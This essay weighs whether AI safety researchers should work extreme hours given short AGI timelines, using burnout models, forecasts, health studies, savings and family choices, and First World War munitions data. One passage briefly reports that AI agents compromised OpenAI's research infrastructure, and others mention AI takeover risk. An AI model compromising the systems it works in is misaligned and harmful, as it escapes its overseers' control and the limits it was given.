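Being happy for a friend who gets engaged means imagining decades of marriage, and she doesn't want to spoil that by silently counting down the time left. She also fears becoming arrogant. People who expect the world to change within two years can start to pity everyone else, seeing commuters and schoolchildren as struggling in vain against something they can't see coming. That pity would be hard to excuse if the forecast is wrong, and she doesn't want to look at people that way even if it is right.

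One of Sarah's reasons relates more directly to the quality of work. She cites Spencer Greenberg, who writes about clear thinking, on how believing you have only one option can keep you in a bad job or an abusive relationship. Sarah thinks that believing you have very little time has a similar effect, because when every chance looks like one of the last, people act on impulse and overlook options that take years to produce results. Her examples are wasted money and regrettable nights out, but a researcher who takes the first job offered because there may never be another is making the same mistake.

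She doesn't say how many hours anyone should work. Many readers could follow her advice while working 50 hours a week, but it would be hard at 70. She loves coffee in bed on Sunday mornings, going to the pub with her housemates and wasting the whole next day recovering. She also says she simply prefers to live this way. That is a good reason for her to do so, but it gives Ruiz, who finds such things trivial, no reason to do the same.

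### Reconsidering in 2028

Valentine, who co-founded the Center for Applied Rationality and left in 2018, worried about how long people can stay frightened. *Consider chilling out in 2028* compares a house on fire with one sinking into quicksand over decades. Alarming everyone inside makes sense in a fire. The quicksand may be just as deadly, but nobody can stay in fight-or-flight mode for decades. If there is no quick way out, the alarm leaves everyone exhausted and scared while the house keeps sinking.

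Valentine proposed a kind of "stop loss order", which in finance is a standing instruction to sell an asset if its price falls to a set level. Investors decide in advance because they may not think clearly once they are losing money. Valentine argued that the community should seriously reconsider its focus on doom if the situation in January 2028 felt basically the same as in June 2025, but wasn't asking anyone to stop before then.

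Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, objected that most forecasters had never committed to 2028. Most of the people he knew with reasonably short timelines thought 2032 to 2037 was the most likely period. He estimated that 2028 made no sense as a test for about 80% of the forecasts people had registered. He recalled that even *AI 2027* put more probability on 2029 than on 2027. Most of these people would therefore learn very little from an uneventful 2028.

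Valentine hadn't known this, and had mostly heard people worrying about the next few years. Another commenter thought the reason was publicity, since *AI 2027* had its own website, animations and a YouTube video, and forecasts pointing to the 2030s didn't. A newcomer who adopts the field's most famous forecast may set their working hours for a three-year sprint while their colleagues plan for ten years.

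Few people in late 2026 would say that AI feels the way it did in mid-2025. But Valentine had expected the situation to keep looking worse, and wanted a way to tell whether this was because the danger was growing or because the community habitually felt that way. Nobody in the discussion found a test that would clearly separate the two explanations by 2028.

The idea works better if people choose their own dates. A commenter in the same discussion suggested that those who expect the world to end in 2027 should commit to relaxing in 2028, while those who expect it in 2030 or later should take a break in 2026 and then return to work. If Salamon had set such a date in 2009, she would have had to reconsider cutting corners by 2019 at the latest. Another commenter asked why anyone should wait, since people can calm down now without giving up useful work.

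## The case for saving extreme effort for the final period

Some people agree that AI safety will need a sprint but think it is too early to start one. In *How do we prepare for final crunch time?* (2021), LessWrong writer Eli Tyre asked what people should do in 2021 if most of the useful alignment work would happen in the last few years before AGI, a claim he sometimes heard. He answered that they should get the people who will be working then, whether today's researchers or their successors, as ready as possible.

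The claim is most plausible for experiments. In 2021 researchers could learn little about dangerous AI systems from the ones they had, which weren't powerful enough. Tyre expected that near the end they would have systems built like the dangerous ones and clever enough to misbehave in fairly realistic ways. Some researchers thought experiments would never be enough, because training away an AI's visible faults may leave hidden ones. They wanted something closer to mathematical proof. Tyre replied that theory often follows from practical skill.

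*Slowing AI* notes that people often say time near the end is worth more, then asks what would make that true. Nobody has measured the difference, but an invented example shows how much it matters. Suppose a researcher has five years left, and sprinting raises their output by 25%. Four years of sprinting leave them so worn out that they produce half the normal amount in the fifth. One unit is the value of a year of steady work at the start.

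| Plan | Every year counts the same | The last year counts ten times as much |
|---|---|---|
| Sprint for four years, finish exhausted | 5.5 | 10 |
| Steady pace throughout | 5.0 | 14 |
| Steady pace for four years, then sprint | 5.25 | 16.5 |

Sprinting early wins narrowly if every year counts the same, but it is easily the worst plan if the last year counts tenfold, mostly because the early sprinter is exhausted by then. If four years of sprinting reduced the final year's output by only a tenth, the early sprinter would tie with the steady worker at 14. Someone who can work 70 hours a week for years without wearing out has little reason to hold back.

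### Rehearsals, rest and drills

Tyre thought it senseless to lose hours in the final period to procrastination or poor sleep, so he wanted people to fix both beforehand. He also suggested that they spend a week or a month every year maximizing their research productivity, whatever effort or money that took. His example was paying someone to stay near him all day so that he could talk through a problem as soon as he got stuck. A full salary for that is hard to justify in an ordinary year but might be a bargain in the last one. People could use the yearly rehearsal to learn whether it helps, and they might also find habits worth keeping.

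His advice on rest contradicts the usual picture of a sprint. He warned that ambitious people already work past the point where another hour does harm, and that the temptation to do so will grow when everything seems to depend on them. People who avoid that mistake may still grudgingly rest only as much as they need to function, which is less than would maximize their output.

Tyre recalled that Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to write about the dangers of AI, had wondered whether to take two days off between research days, because his research seemed better after two days of rest. That schedule leaves about 2.3 research days a week, so each would have to be worth 2.1 ordinary days to match a five-day week. That would be hard to achieve in a job full of email, but it is conceivable for someone whose year depends on two or three good ideas.

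Tyre wanted each person to find their own best amount of rest by binary search, trying a lot and then a little, seeing which works better, and narrowing the range. This is hard to do in research, where it may take a year to learn whether an idea was any good, while a programmer can count finished features after two weeks. Testing a 70-hour week for two weeks also doesn't show whether someone can sustain it for longer.

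Daniel Kokotajlo, later one of the forecasters behind *AI 2027*, liked the idea of rehearsals. In a reply to Tyre, he described "fire drills" that he and his colleagues at the research group AI Impacts had discussed. For a day or a week, everyone would pretend that DeepMind had just announced a system that passes the Turing test, meaning it converses so well that people take it for a human. In the scenario, DeepMind would demonstrate the system in a week, two journalists wanted interviews, and there was an emergency meeting at five. The group never got around to trying a drill.

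Kokotajlo also proposed "snap drills", in which a team takes its goals for the next two months and sees how many it can reach in a week. Two months of 40-hour weeks come to about 350 hours, and even a 70-hour week supplies only a fifth of that, so a snap drill would give people more practice in choosing what to drop than in working long hours. His favorite idea, which takes even less effort, was to imagine every so often that you have just learned AI is about to advance very rapidly, and think through what you would do.

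Another reader speculated that groups of two to four people could produce far more once they trust each other and know how the others talk, so they would have to build that trust and familiarity beforehand. Another expected outsiders to join at the last minute, as BioNTech did when it switched from cancer treatments to a COVID-19 vaccine.

Lastly, Tyre worried that people under such pressure would deceive themselves or become frantic or depressed. He didn't know how to train the steadiness they would need. Kokotajlo wondered whether armies train medics and officers to think clearly in danger or mostly select people who already can. Even if armies mostly select such people, drills could help identify them.

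### Cotra's crunch time

In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Ajeya Cotra marked the start of the final period more clearly, as the point when AI has fully, or almost fully, automated AI research at the leading company. Progress expected to take ten or more years might then take one or two, or even six months. For part of that time, AI could do a great deal of safety work while people could still control it. Cotra wants society to use this window to move as much AI labor as possible from building better AI to work such as helping align successor systems, patching software before attackers find the flaws, and preparing defenses against new diseases.

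The plan requires a window of at least six months or a year, and people have to notice it coming. AI also has to be good at something besides AI research. Cotra can imagine systems that are very good at making the next AI learn faster but useless for everything else. People would then know they had six months left but couldn't get help from AI.

Cotra thinks the most likely failure is that companies simply won't make the switch. They say they will use AI for safety but haven't said how much of it. A company with AI equivalent to 100,000 very smart people might put the equivalent of only 100 on safety, because its competitors are close behind. She would much rather stretch the whole transition over ten or twenty years.

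She was talking mostly about AI labor and the money to buy it, and didn't tell anyone to work 80-hour weeks once the window opens. She also said that people "absolutely shouldn't be waiting until crunch time to do anything at all." Some preparations take several years and can't be done in a final sprint. Her examples include stockpiling vaccines and protective equipment, and familiarizing people with ideas such as a treaty between the US and China to slow AI down.

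A short window strengthens Tyre's case for arriving rested. Cotra took four months off in 2024 after eight years of hard work, though the difficulties she described were mainly about feeling alone in a new role, not long hours. Someone who needed the same break at the start of a twelve-month window would miss a third of it.

### What an hour is worth when AI does research

Suppose a safety researcher gives up six weekends to build testing software that an AI agent could build in an afternoon in 2028. The only benefit is that the team can use the software before then. That may be enough if the tests change what the team studies next, but otherwise the researcher might as well have taken those weekends off.

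Agents already do much of this kind of work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August the company's research organization was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labor. But the agents' abilities are uneven. Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) reports that OpenAI's agents completed, without help, 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex tasks involving inference code, the software that runs a finished model. Staying up to watch a training run is therefore becoming a poor use of a person's time, though people are still needed to write inference code.

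Human direction may become more valuable as AI does more of the research. *Additive versus Multiplicative model of AI-assisted research*, a LessWrong post, compares two simple models. In the additive model, total output is the sum of human and AI research. If people contribute 10 units and AI contributes 990, people who get 20% more done raise the total from 1,000 to 1,002. In the multiplicative model, people direct and judge research that AI carries out, so doing that 20% better raises the total from 1,000 to 1,200.

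Judging research for 20% more hours is different from judging it 20% better. A commenter on the post found language models useful only for questions they could almost answer already, because then they could spot a wrong answer. The commenter called the models a competence multiplier and added that some competence values are negative. If a tired researcher approves a flawed experiment at midnight, the models may have repeated the flaw a hundred times by morning.

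The evidence so far favors the multiplicative picture, at least for coding. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analyzed about 400,000 sessions with the company's coding agent. People typically made most of the decisions about what to do, and the agent did more work per instruction when they had more expertise in the subject. At OpenAI, people still set research priorities, and over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks involved at least one human intervention. OpenAI expects the tasks that are hardest to automate to take up a growing share of researchers' effort and become the main bottlenecks.

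This argument supports keeping researchers rested more than it supports leaving them idle, since expertise takes years to build. It also gives people a new reason to stay available. If an agent gets stuck at nine in the evening and nobody checks until nine the next morning, the project loses twelve hours. But fixing the problem may take only ten minutes, and a team can take turns covering evenings without everyone working a 70-hour week.

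Human judgment may not stay scarce for long. Someone replying to the additive-versus-multiplicative post predicted that supervising AI as one would a graduate student would soon stop being the bottleneck. They preferred to work on scalable oversight, or ways to check AI systems too capable for people to check unaided, so that everyone could safely use stronger models. The post's author answered that nobody can scientifically measure whether those checks keep the risk of catastrophe the same.

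Anthropic's results give the skeptic some support. *When AI builds itself* distinguishes engineering from research, which includes deciding what experiments to run and which ideas to try next. The company compared its model Claude with human researchers at difficult points in real research sessions. Claude's choice of next step was better 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. Choosing one step is much easier than choosing what to study for a year. Still, if AI learns to do both, human hours may be most valuable some time before the end, and a person who saves their strength for the last six months will have waited too long.

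### Has the final period already begun?

People can save extreme effort for the final period only if they can recognize when it starts. AI companies improve their systems gradually, so a system might become dangerous without any single release marking the change. A commenter on Tyre's post asked who would declare crunch time, and feared that people would spend much of it arguing about whether to declare it. Open Philanthropy, the grantmaker that employed Cotra at the time of her sabbatical, sometimes required two to four layers of approval for ordinary grants. She could easily imagine the organization dithering over a decision to spend billions.

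Some people think the final period has already started. Nathan Labenz, a podcast host, wrote in The Cognitive Revolution's *It's Crunch Time* in April 2026 that "crunch time is arguably here now". A month earlier, Cotra had posted that she had underestimated AI again. Anyone who began sprinting that April has now been doing so for more than seven months.

Late 2026 looks like the approach to crunch time as Cotra defines it. Anthropic estimates that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development (Campbell, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*, 2026), which is well short of almost full automation. In August, the company said AI had made its research significantly faster but probably not yet twice as fast (Benzinga, *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns*, 2026).

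By Tyre's reasoning, the final period has arguably begun. He was waiting for systems capable enough to go wrong in realistic ways, and in July OpenAI discovered that agents had compromised its research infrastructure. Researchers who study that kind of failure no longer have to rely on toy examples. OpenAI also aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, about fifteen months from now.

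To provide better warning, Cotra wants companies to publish their best internal test scores every three months and report how much of their code AI both writes and reviews. She thinks rumors at San Francisco parties won't persuade governments to act. Individuals could also pick a signal in advance. For example, a researcher might decide to clear their calendar once AI agents can finish most of the researcher's weekly tasks unaided.

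Missing the signal also does less harm than it might seem. In the five-year example, a steady worker who never notices the last year still achieves 14, while someone who sprinted too early achieves 10. If the last year is already under way, sprinting yields 12.5 and a steady pace yields 10. On these numbers, a person choosing between an open-ended sprint and a steady pace should sprint only if they are more than about 62% sure that this is the last year.

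An end date makes the gamble much safer. In this example, someone who sprints for a year, finds they were wrong and recovers completely loses nothing. Real people may not recover completely, which is a good reason to start with rehearsals as short as Tyre's.

Saving effort for later makes no sense for people who expect AI to go from useful to uncontrollable within days or weeks. Cotra accepts that her plan fails in that case, because probably nobody would notice in time. Only work done beforehand would help, and the choice would be between sprinting now and keeping a steady pace.

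## How near the deadline must be to justify giving up health, relationships and savings

Someone who sprints is betting that the deadline is close, but serious forecasts range from next year to 2050 and beyond. The choice is easy at either end of that range. Almost anyone would give up a few weekends for work due by March, and few people would give up having children to get ahead on a problem due in 2050. Most people in AI safety have to choose without knowing which deadline they face.

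### Forecasts in late 2026

Paul Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center and recently joined OpenAI's board, gives one of the shorter timelines. He sees a one in three chance that a superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government could exist within a year unless companies slow down (Patel 2026, *Paul Christiano*).

Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, think a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027, again assuming no deliberate slowdown. This roughly means AI good enough that a company would rather have only AI researchers than only the best human ones. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028. Less than three months earlier, Daniel Kokotajlo, the most bullish of the group, had given the superhuman researcher a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. The group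 changed its forecasts mainly because METR, which evaluates AI systems, estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate.

Demis Hassabis, who founded Google DeepMind, expects AGI in two to three years (Kanchwala, *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years*, 2026). The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expects superintelligence by 2030 (*Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, 2026). The AI researcher Ege Erdil is more skeptical. In a debate hosted by Patel (*AI researchers debate what we should do next*, 2026), Erdil gave about a 20% chance that AI will become more competent than any human expert before 2029 through an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves AI. Kokotajlo put the chance above 50%. Erdil's median forecast for full automation is 2040.

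The longest forecast comes from a panel of experts in Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). The median expert gave an 80% chance that AGI will exist before 2100. Assuming it does, the median expert expected it in 2050 and gave a 25% chance that it will arrive by 2039. Together these answers imply roughly a 20% chance of AGI by 2039. Under the panel's demanding definition, AGI had to outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labor.

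There are good reasons to think the panel's forecasts of AI progress are too slow. The panel answered in April and May, before METR published its estimate. It also predicted that by the end of 2026 AI would be able to do, with 80% reliability, software tasks that take a human expert 3.4 hours. METR had already published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes before the survey closed.

Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, checked 18 months of forecasts and found that nearly everyone had expected too little progress. The main exception was company leaders, whose predictions for the next six months tended to take six to eighteen months to come true. If Hassabis is wrong by the same proportion, his forecast of two to three years could mean two to nine.

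These forecasts also describe different events. If AI takes over a researcher's work in two years but most office jobs last another decade, the researcher could still need a pension.

Successful campaigning can also postpone the deadline. Lifland and colleagues concluded from their forecast that companies urgently need to pause or slow AI development. If campaigners win a five-year pause, they will have five more years of work to do, without the help of those who burned out winning it.

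### A model of sprinting and burnout

This model is only an illustration. A steady worker produces one unit of useful work a year. A sprinter produces 1.25, but at the end of each year some of the remaining sprinters burn out and never return. The table shows average output per person by the time AGI arrives.

| Years until AGI | Steady pace | Sprint, 20% burn out each year | Sprint, 5% burn out each year |
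|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| 2 | 2 | 2.25 | 2.44 |
| 3 | 3 | 3.05 | 3.57 |
| 4 | 4 | 3.69 | 4.64 |
| 10 | 10 | 5.58 | 10.03 |

If a fifth of sprinters burn out each year, sprinters will have done slightly more work than marathoners after three years, but less after four. Their lead never exceeds three months' work, because a short deadline leaves little time for the extra effort to add up. If AGI takes ten years, they end up more than four years of work behind.

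If AGI is equally likely to arrive in two years or ten, a steady worker produces 6.00 units on average and a sprinter 3.91. Sprinting makes sense only if a person is about 95% sure of the two-year deadline, or believes that work is worth about 18 times as much if AGI comes in two years as it is if AGI comes in ten.

Sprinters do better over ten years if those still working after two switch to a steady pace and stop burning out. The average for everyone who started is then 7.37 units, including the 36% who left in the first two years. Sprinting would still make sense only if work in the two-year case were worth about 11 times as much as work in the ten-year case.

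If only 5% burn out each year, the two paces instead tie at ten years. With equal odds of a two-year or ten-year deadline, sprinting wins, averaging 6.23 to 6.00. At those odds, the two paces break even if about 6% burn out each year.

Many arguments that seem to be about timelines may therefore be about burnout. Two researchers could agree on every forecast above, yet only one might be right to sprint, because she has worked 60 hours a week for years without trouble. Someone who has burned out before should assume a much higher rate of burnout. It would help if people in these arguments said what share of sprinters they expect to be lost to burnout within three years. That share is about one in seven at a rate of 5% a year, and nearly half at 20%.

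How long burnout lasts matters as much as how often it happens. The model assumes that burnout ends a career. If instead a fifth of sprinters burn out each year, but each takes one year off and then sprints again, sprinters average about 10.6 units over ten years, slightly more than steady workers. In the long run, sprinters produce more as long as their average absence is shorter than about 15 months.

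This is the most favorable assumption for sprinting, since people who recover from burnout may not want to go back to the hours that caused it. The model also assumes that sprinting adds 25% to output, which may be too high, and it leaves out the value of experience.

### Is work worth more if AGI comes soon?

Sprinters can answer that a year of safety work does far more good if AGI is near, because few people will have had time to help. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) examines this claim by comparing worlds in which AI has fully automated AI research by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045. When it was written, in January 2026, the end of 2027 was about two years away and the end of 2035 about ten, so the comparison fits the model well.

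The good someone does by working to prevent an AI takeover depends on how much they reduce the risk and on how good the future would be without a takeover, though people often consider only the risk. The two researchers who made the estimates thought the future would be about 30% to 50% better in the 2035 case than in the 2027 case, mainly because rapid progress makes it easier for a handful of people to seize control. Someone who could reduce the risk of takeover by one percentage point in the 2035 case would therefore have to reduce it by about 1.3 to 1.5 points in the 2027 case to do as much good.

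Forethought thinks experienced researchers and policymakers who can start immediately may well pass that test and should focus on short timelines. Donors probably should not, since it is hard to spend tens of billions of dollars well in two years. People who want to improve the future in other ways, such as preventing coups, may do the most good by planning for 2045.

There is a reasonable case for choosing projects with a short deadline in mind, but sprinting is much harder to justify. In the model, it made sense only if work in the two-year case was worth about 18 times as much as work in the ten-year case. If the future is also 30% to 50% better in the ten-year case, work in the two-year case would have to reduce takeover risk by about 23 to 27 times as much.

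Less crowding is unlikely to make that much difference. Forethought estimates that the effective altruism community has grown by 10% to 25% a year. At those rates, it would grow two- to sixfold in eight years. If each person's contribution shrank in proportion, work in the short case would be worth two to six times as much. That is well below 18, and below the 11 needed by sprinters who slow down after two years.

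Some people could still meet the higher threshold. An engineer with one chance to fix a dangerous flaw before a company automates its research might do more good that month than in the following decade. Forethought's numbers are also very rough. The researchers say a slightly different model, or the same exercise on another day, could have made the future look best in the short case.

People also argue for doing short-timeline work now because long-timeline work can wait. This is a sensible way to decide which tasks to do first, but using it to justify long hours assumes that the person will still be able to work when the later tasks come up. A researcher can spend 40 hours a week on tests for next year's models and, if AGI doesn't arrive, move on to long-timeline work.

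### Health

*Working hours and cardiovascular disease* reports that research for the World Health Organization and the International Labour Organization linked working at least 55 hours a week to a 35% higher risk of stroke and a 17% higher risk of ischemic heart disease, in which the heart gets too little blood. Using such figures, Pega, Náfrádi and colleagues (2021) estimated for the two organizations, in *Global, regional, and national burdens of ischemic heart disease and stroke*, that 745,194 deaths worldwide in 2016 were attributable to long hours.

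Mika Kivimäki and colleagues had found much the same in 2015, when they combined studies that followed more than 500,000 initially healthy people. Those working 55 or more hours a week had a 33% higher risk of stroke and a 13% higher risk of heart disease than those working 35 to 40. The risk of stroke also seemed to rise with the number of hours. In a 2018 update, *Long Working Hours and Risk of Cardiovascular Disease*, Virtanen and Kivimäki lowered these estimates to 21% for stroke and 12% for heart disease, and called the evidence somewhat inconsistent.

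The risks behind these percentages are small. In Kivimäki's data, about 0.3% of people had a stroke in roughly seven years, and long hours would raise that to about 0.4%. The risk of heart disease would rise from about 0.8% to 0.9% over eight and a half years. If long hours cause the whole difference and the harm builds up evenly, three years of long hours would produce about one extra stroke or case of heart disease for every 1,300 people.

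Long hours may not cause all of the health problems linked to them. People who work long hours also tend to have more demanding jobs and more pressure to perform, which can also harm health. Skeptical reviewers of the research on long hours conclude that it doesn't support a robust direct causal effect of hours on physical or mental health.

But the studies could also understate the danger to someone who works 70 hours a week for a decade. They generally recorded people's hours once and checked their health years later, and many people change their schedules in the meantime. Among Canadians who worked long hours, only 66% of the men and 48% of the women were still doing so two years later. The studies are therefore a better measure of the risk from working long hours at some point than from continuing to do so for years.

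Someone with a three-year horizon can discount harm that takes twenty years to appear only as far as they trust the forecast. A person who gives AGI a 40% chance of arriving within three years still has a 60% chance of living past that date in a world without AGI, with whatever damage they have done to their heart through overwork.

If AGI does arrive, its effect on medicine could make slow damage to health matter less and early death matter more. *Eleven Practical Ways to Prepare for AGI*, a 2026 LessWrong post, predicts that AGI will cure many conditions that doctors now call permanent. But if medicine could also let people live far longer, someone who died in 2029 would lose much more than the forty or fifty years people now expect to lose. The post therefore advises readers to avoid motorcycles, hard drugs and drowsy driving. By this reasoning, a researcher who works until midnight should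 worry more about driving home tired than about heart disease decades later.

Some harms also appear well within three years. In studies of British civil servants and Canadian workers, women who worked long hours were about twice as likely to develop depression, though the same studies found no such effect in men. Among Dutch workers, men working more than 40 hours a week were less likely to be depressed than men working 36 to 40, perhaps partly because people who feel well can work more. This evidence is too mixed to predict whether any one person will become depressed, but a depressed researcher loses working time before the deadline, so the risk matters even to someone who cares only about the next three years.

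The same is true of everyday habits. In *How do AI timelines affect how you live your life?*, a LessWrong discussion, one person had decided that being a "health nut" was no longer worth it. They tried caring less about what they ate, but found that eating too much unhealthy food wasn't worth it either, because it immediately made them feel worse physically and mentally. If AGI is near, people may have less reason to exercise to avoid a heart attack at 70, but they have as much reason as before to exercise if it helps them think better that afternoon.

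### Retirement savings

Wong (2025) reported in The Atlantic article *The AI Doomers Are Getting Doomier* that some people working on AI risk were no longer saving for retirement. Others are torn, including Steven Adler, a safety researcher who had recently left OpenAI. He wrote that when he thought about how much to save, he couldn't help wondering whether humanity would survive until he retired (Fortune, 2025).

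Some optimists also see no need to save, including Elon Musk, who claims AI will create so much abundance that people won't need savings (Fortune, *Elon Musk says saving for retirement is irrelevant*). The economist Allison Schrager replied in *Musk Is Wrong About AI and Retirement* (2026) that AI can't suspend the basic laws of economics. She is also optimistic about AI, which is partly why she owns shares in an index fund.

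If AI kills everyone or makes everyone rich, savings make little difference. One simple rule is therefore to save in proportion to the chance that AGI won't arrive before retirement. A 30-year-old who would normally save $1,000 a month and puts that chance at 30% would save $300 instead.

Averaging over possible futures is a poor way to plan for retirement, because the 30-year-old will live in only one of them. If AGI doesn't come, they will need all of the money and have less than a third of it. For the same reason, people insure a house for its full value even if it has only a 1% chance of burning down.

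A simple calculation shows how much this objection changes the answer. Suppose someone divides a fixed sum between now and retirement, earns no interest, and gets the same benefit from each doubling of what they spend. If they were certain to need the money later, they would normally save half. With a 30% chance of needing it, they should save about 23%, or 46% of the normal amount. With a 50% chance, they should save two-thirds of the normal amount. People who are more afraid of poverty in old age should save more.

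So short timelines can justify saving less, but a person has to be very confident in them to justify saving nothing. The rule also ignores futures between extinction and abundance. If people lose their jobs to AI years before governments share out the gains, they will need their savings most during those years. Narayanan (2026) argues in *What will be left for us to work on?* that no milestone in a lab will suddenly put everyone out of work. If he is right, many people will need money for a long time after companies announce AGI.

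Where someone lives matters too. A young doctor in India wrote in the LessWrong discussion that he would more likely than not be dead by his forties. He was saving anyway, in case AI caused mass unemployment first, and hoped to emigrate to a country rich enough to support its citizens.

*Eleven Practical Ways to Prepare for AGI* advises readers to spend money on a trip to Italy now, because it will add little to their lives in 2040 if AGI makes everyone richer, and nothing if AGI kills them. It argues that people in their thirties or younger will usually get more from a dollar spent today than from one spent after 2050. It still recommends emergency savings and warns against running up credit card debt.

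A commenter replied that money in the stock market could multiply enormously if AI takes off, and might determine a person's share of the universe's resources. The author doubted that an ordinary investor's extra $7,500 would matter in a world where democracy has failed and a few people own hundreds of billions. That seems right, but savings could still help in a much less extreme future. An index fund may do well if AI replaces its owner's job, so it can protect against the lost income.

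Savings also affect how people work now. A researcher with a year's expenses in the bank can take an unpaid month to recover, or leave an employer whose conduct worries them. Someone who has spent everything on the assumption that AGI arrives in 2028 may have to stay and work whatever hours the employer wants. People who plan to sprint need savings more than most, because they are more likely to need time off.

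### Children and partners

A person who saves too little at 30 can save more at 40, but someone who postpones having children may not be able to have them later.

*Eleven Practical Ways to Prepare for AGI* predicts that in the 2030s fertility medicine will make having a child in one's forties about as routine as in one's thirties today, so people needn't rush. The post aims to relieve the pressure on the many women who now settle for the wrong partner because they fear running out of time.

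But waiting for new fertility treatments is poor insurance, because it works out only if AGI arrives in time and goes well. If progress in AI stalls, the treatments may not arrive either, and a woman who waited will face decades of ordinary life without the child she wanted. If AGI kills everyone, she will never have had a child. A couple who would have wanted to wait anyway lose little, but the hope of new treatments is a bad reason for a couple who want a child now to give that up.

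A better reason to delay having a child is that a newborn takes up much of the time and sleep that a sprint would need. A 27-year-old usually loses very little by waiting two years, and waiting may be reasonable if those years really are the most important of their career. For a 39-year-old woman, the same delay could mean never having a biological child. To justify that risk, she would have to be very certain both that the deadline is very near and that her own work will make a difference.

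It also matters whether the delay has an end. Anna Salamon's five years of hard work became thirteen, and a couple who wait "until things are clearer" could find a reason to wait longer each time a new model comes out. They could instead agree on a date to stop waiting, regardless of the forecasts at that time.

Some people hesitate to have children for the child's sake, since a child born in 2027 might not live to grow up. The doctor in India had considered this and still fully intended to marry and have children. He wrote that he would rather have been born even if he had died in an accident at five, and that he expected any child of his to have a life worth living, however short. Parents who disagree may distinguish the small chance of early death that every parent accepts from one they would put at 50%.

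Short timelines can also lead people to prioritize relationships. One person in the LessWrong discussion responded by asking out their crushes, which "worked out well". Another thought there was a decent chance of being dead within ten years and got back together with a former partner of about ten years. *Eleven Practical Ways to Prepare for AGI* advises readers to spend more time with grandparents, who may not live long enough to benefit from better medicine. People who think they may not survive AGI would gain little from postponing relationships until after it.

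Some parents who expect AI to change society within two to five years still save for retirement and raise their children much as they would have a decade ago. They reason that their private choices will make little difference if everyone ends up rich or dead, so they plan for a future in which AI matters about as much as the internet. At work, where they might influence the outcome, they take short timelines seriously. A researcher who follows this approach can choose an urgent project and still go home for dinner, but can't work 70 hours a week for years.

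## Whether long hours raise output

Giving up evenings, savings or the chance to have children for work makes sense only if the extra hours increase output. The best-known attempt to measure whether they do comes from British munitions factories in the First World War.

### Munition workers in 1916

When the First World War began, the British government suspended its limits on hours in factories making war supplies, and men commonly worked 70 to 90 hours a week. In 1915 it set up a committee on munition workers' health, whose investigators copied hours and output from factory records. The economist John Pencavel reanalysed their figures in *The Productivity of Working Hours* (2014), using 122 weekly observations on four groups, about 200 people in all, who made parts for shell fuses. The groups' average week varied from 24 to 72.5 hours with military demand, material shortages and holidays.

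People in each group did the same job but worked different numbers of hours, so comparing them is a better test of the effect of hours than comparing hardworking people with everyone else. Most of the workers earned piece rates, so the factories had good reason to count output accurately.

Pencavel fitted a curve relating output to weekly hours, and allowed its shape to change at 49 hours. Below that point, output was proportional to hours. Above it, each added hour produced less than the one before. Total output peaked at about 63 hours, and people produced about as much in 70 hours as in 56.

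He also found that, in weeks of equal length, output was about 10% lower if people had worked on Sunday. Once he allowed for this, the peak moved from 63 hours to 68, which suggests that part of the harm came from losing the day of rest. The table shows total output calculated from his coefficients, with a 40-hour week and Sunday off set to 100.

| Hours a week | Ignoring Sundays | Sunday off | Sunday worked |
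|---|---|---|---|
| 48 | 120 | 120 | 105 |
| 56 | 136 | 137 | 122 |
| 63 | 140 | 145 | 130 |
| 70 | 135 | 147 | 132 |

Someone working 56 hours with Sundays off would produce less by going to 70 hours with no day off. Compared with a 48-hour week over six days, however, the 70-hour week produces about 10% more if one of Pencavel's estimates is used throughout. Each of the 22 extra hours therefore adds only about a fifth as much as an ordinary hour. Pencavel writes that the 48-hour week produced 1.4% more than the 70-hour week, but his coefficients give that figure only if one takes the hours curve from the estimate that ignores Sundays and the Sunday penalty from the other, which counts some of the harm twice.

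Pencavel's munition workers were as productive in hours 41 to 49 as in the first 40, and hours in the low fifties still added useful output. Their record doesn't fit the claim, made in the forum argument over 70-hour weeks, that people "get dumb fast after hour 40". Pencavel also left out meals, interruptions and setting up, so 49 hours by his count could mean well over 50 at the factory.

The curve is much less certain at very long hours. Few of the observations are above 63 hours, and Pencavel's more cautious reading is that output hardly responds to hours above 60. He also examined 43 women who cut heavy shell forgings, some for as long as 63 hours a week, and found no clear bend in the curve.

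The figures may understate fatigue. People who fell ill dropped out of the count, and those who stayed may have pushed through tiredness to help win the war. Pencavel also compared each week's output with the same week's hours, so any harm that appeared later would be missing. He addressed this in *Recovery from work and the productivity of working hours* (2016), asking whether a long week leaves people too little time to recover before the next. Two economists who studied a call center report that he found it does.

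### How long the gains last

Britain tried extreme hours again in 1940. On May 22, while the army in France was losing most of its equipment, the Minister of Supply ordered people on urgent contracts to work full time seven days a week, as The Spectator's *Hours of Work in War-Time* recounts. *Contrast in War Work*, a July editorial in New Zealand's Evening Post, reports that hours rose by more than half in some cases and that munitions output more than doubled.

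Longer hours can't explain all of that. Even if every extra hour had been as productive as an ordinary one, working 50% longer would have raised output by only 50%. Herbert Morrison, the Minister of Supply, told Parliament that people were also trying harder, and that he didn't think anyone could separate the two effects (Hansard, 1940).

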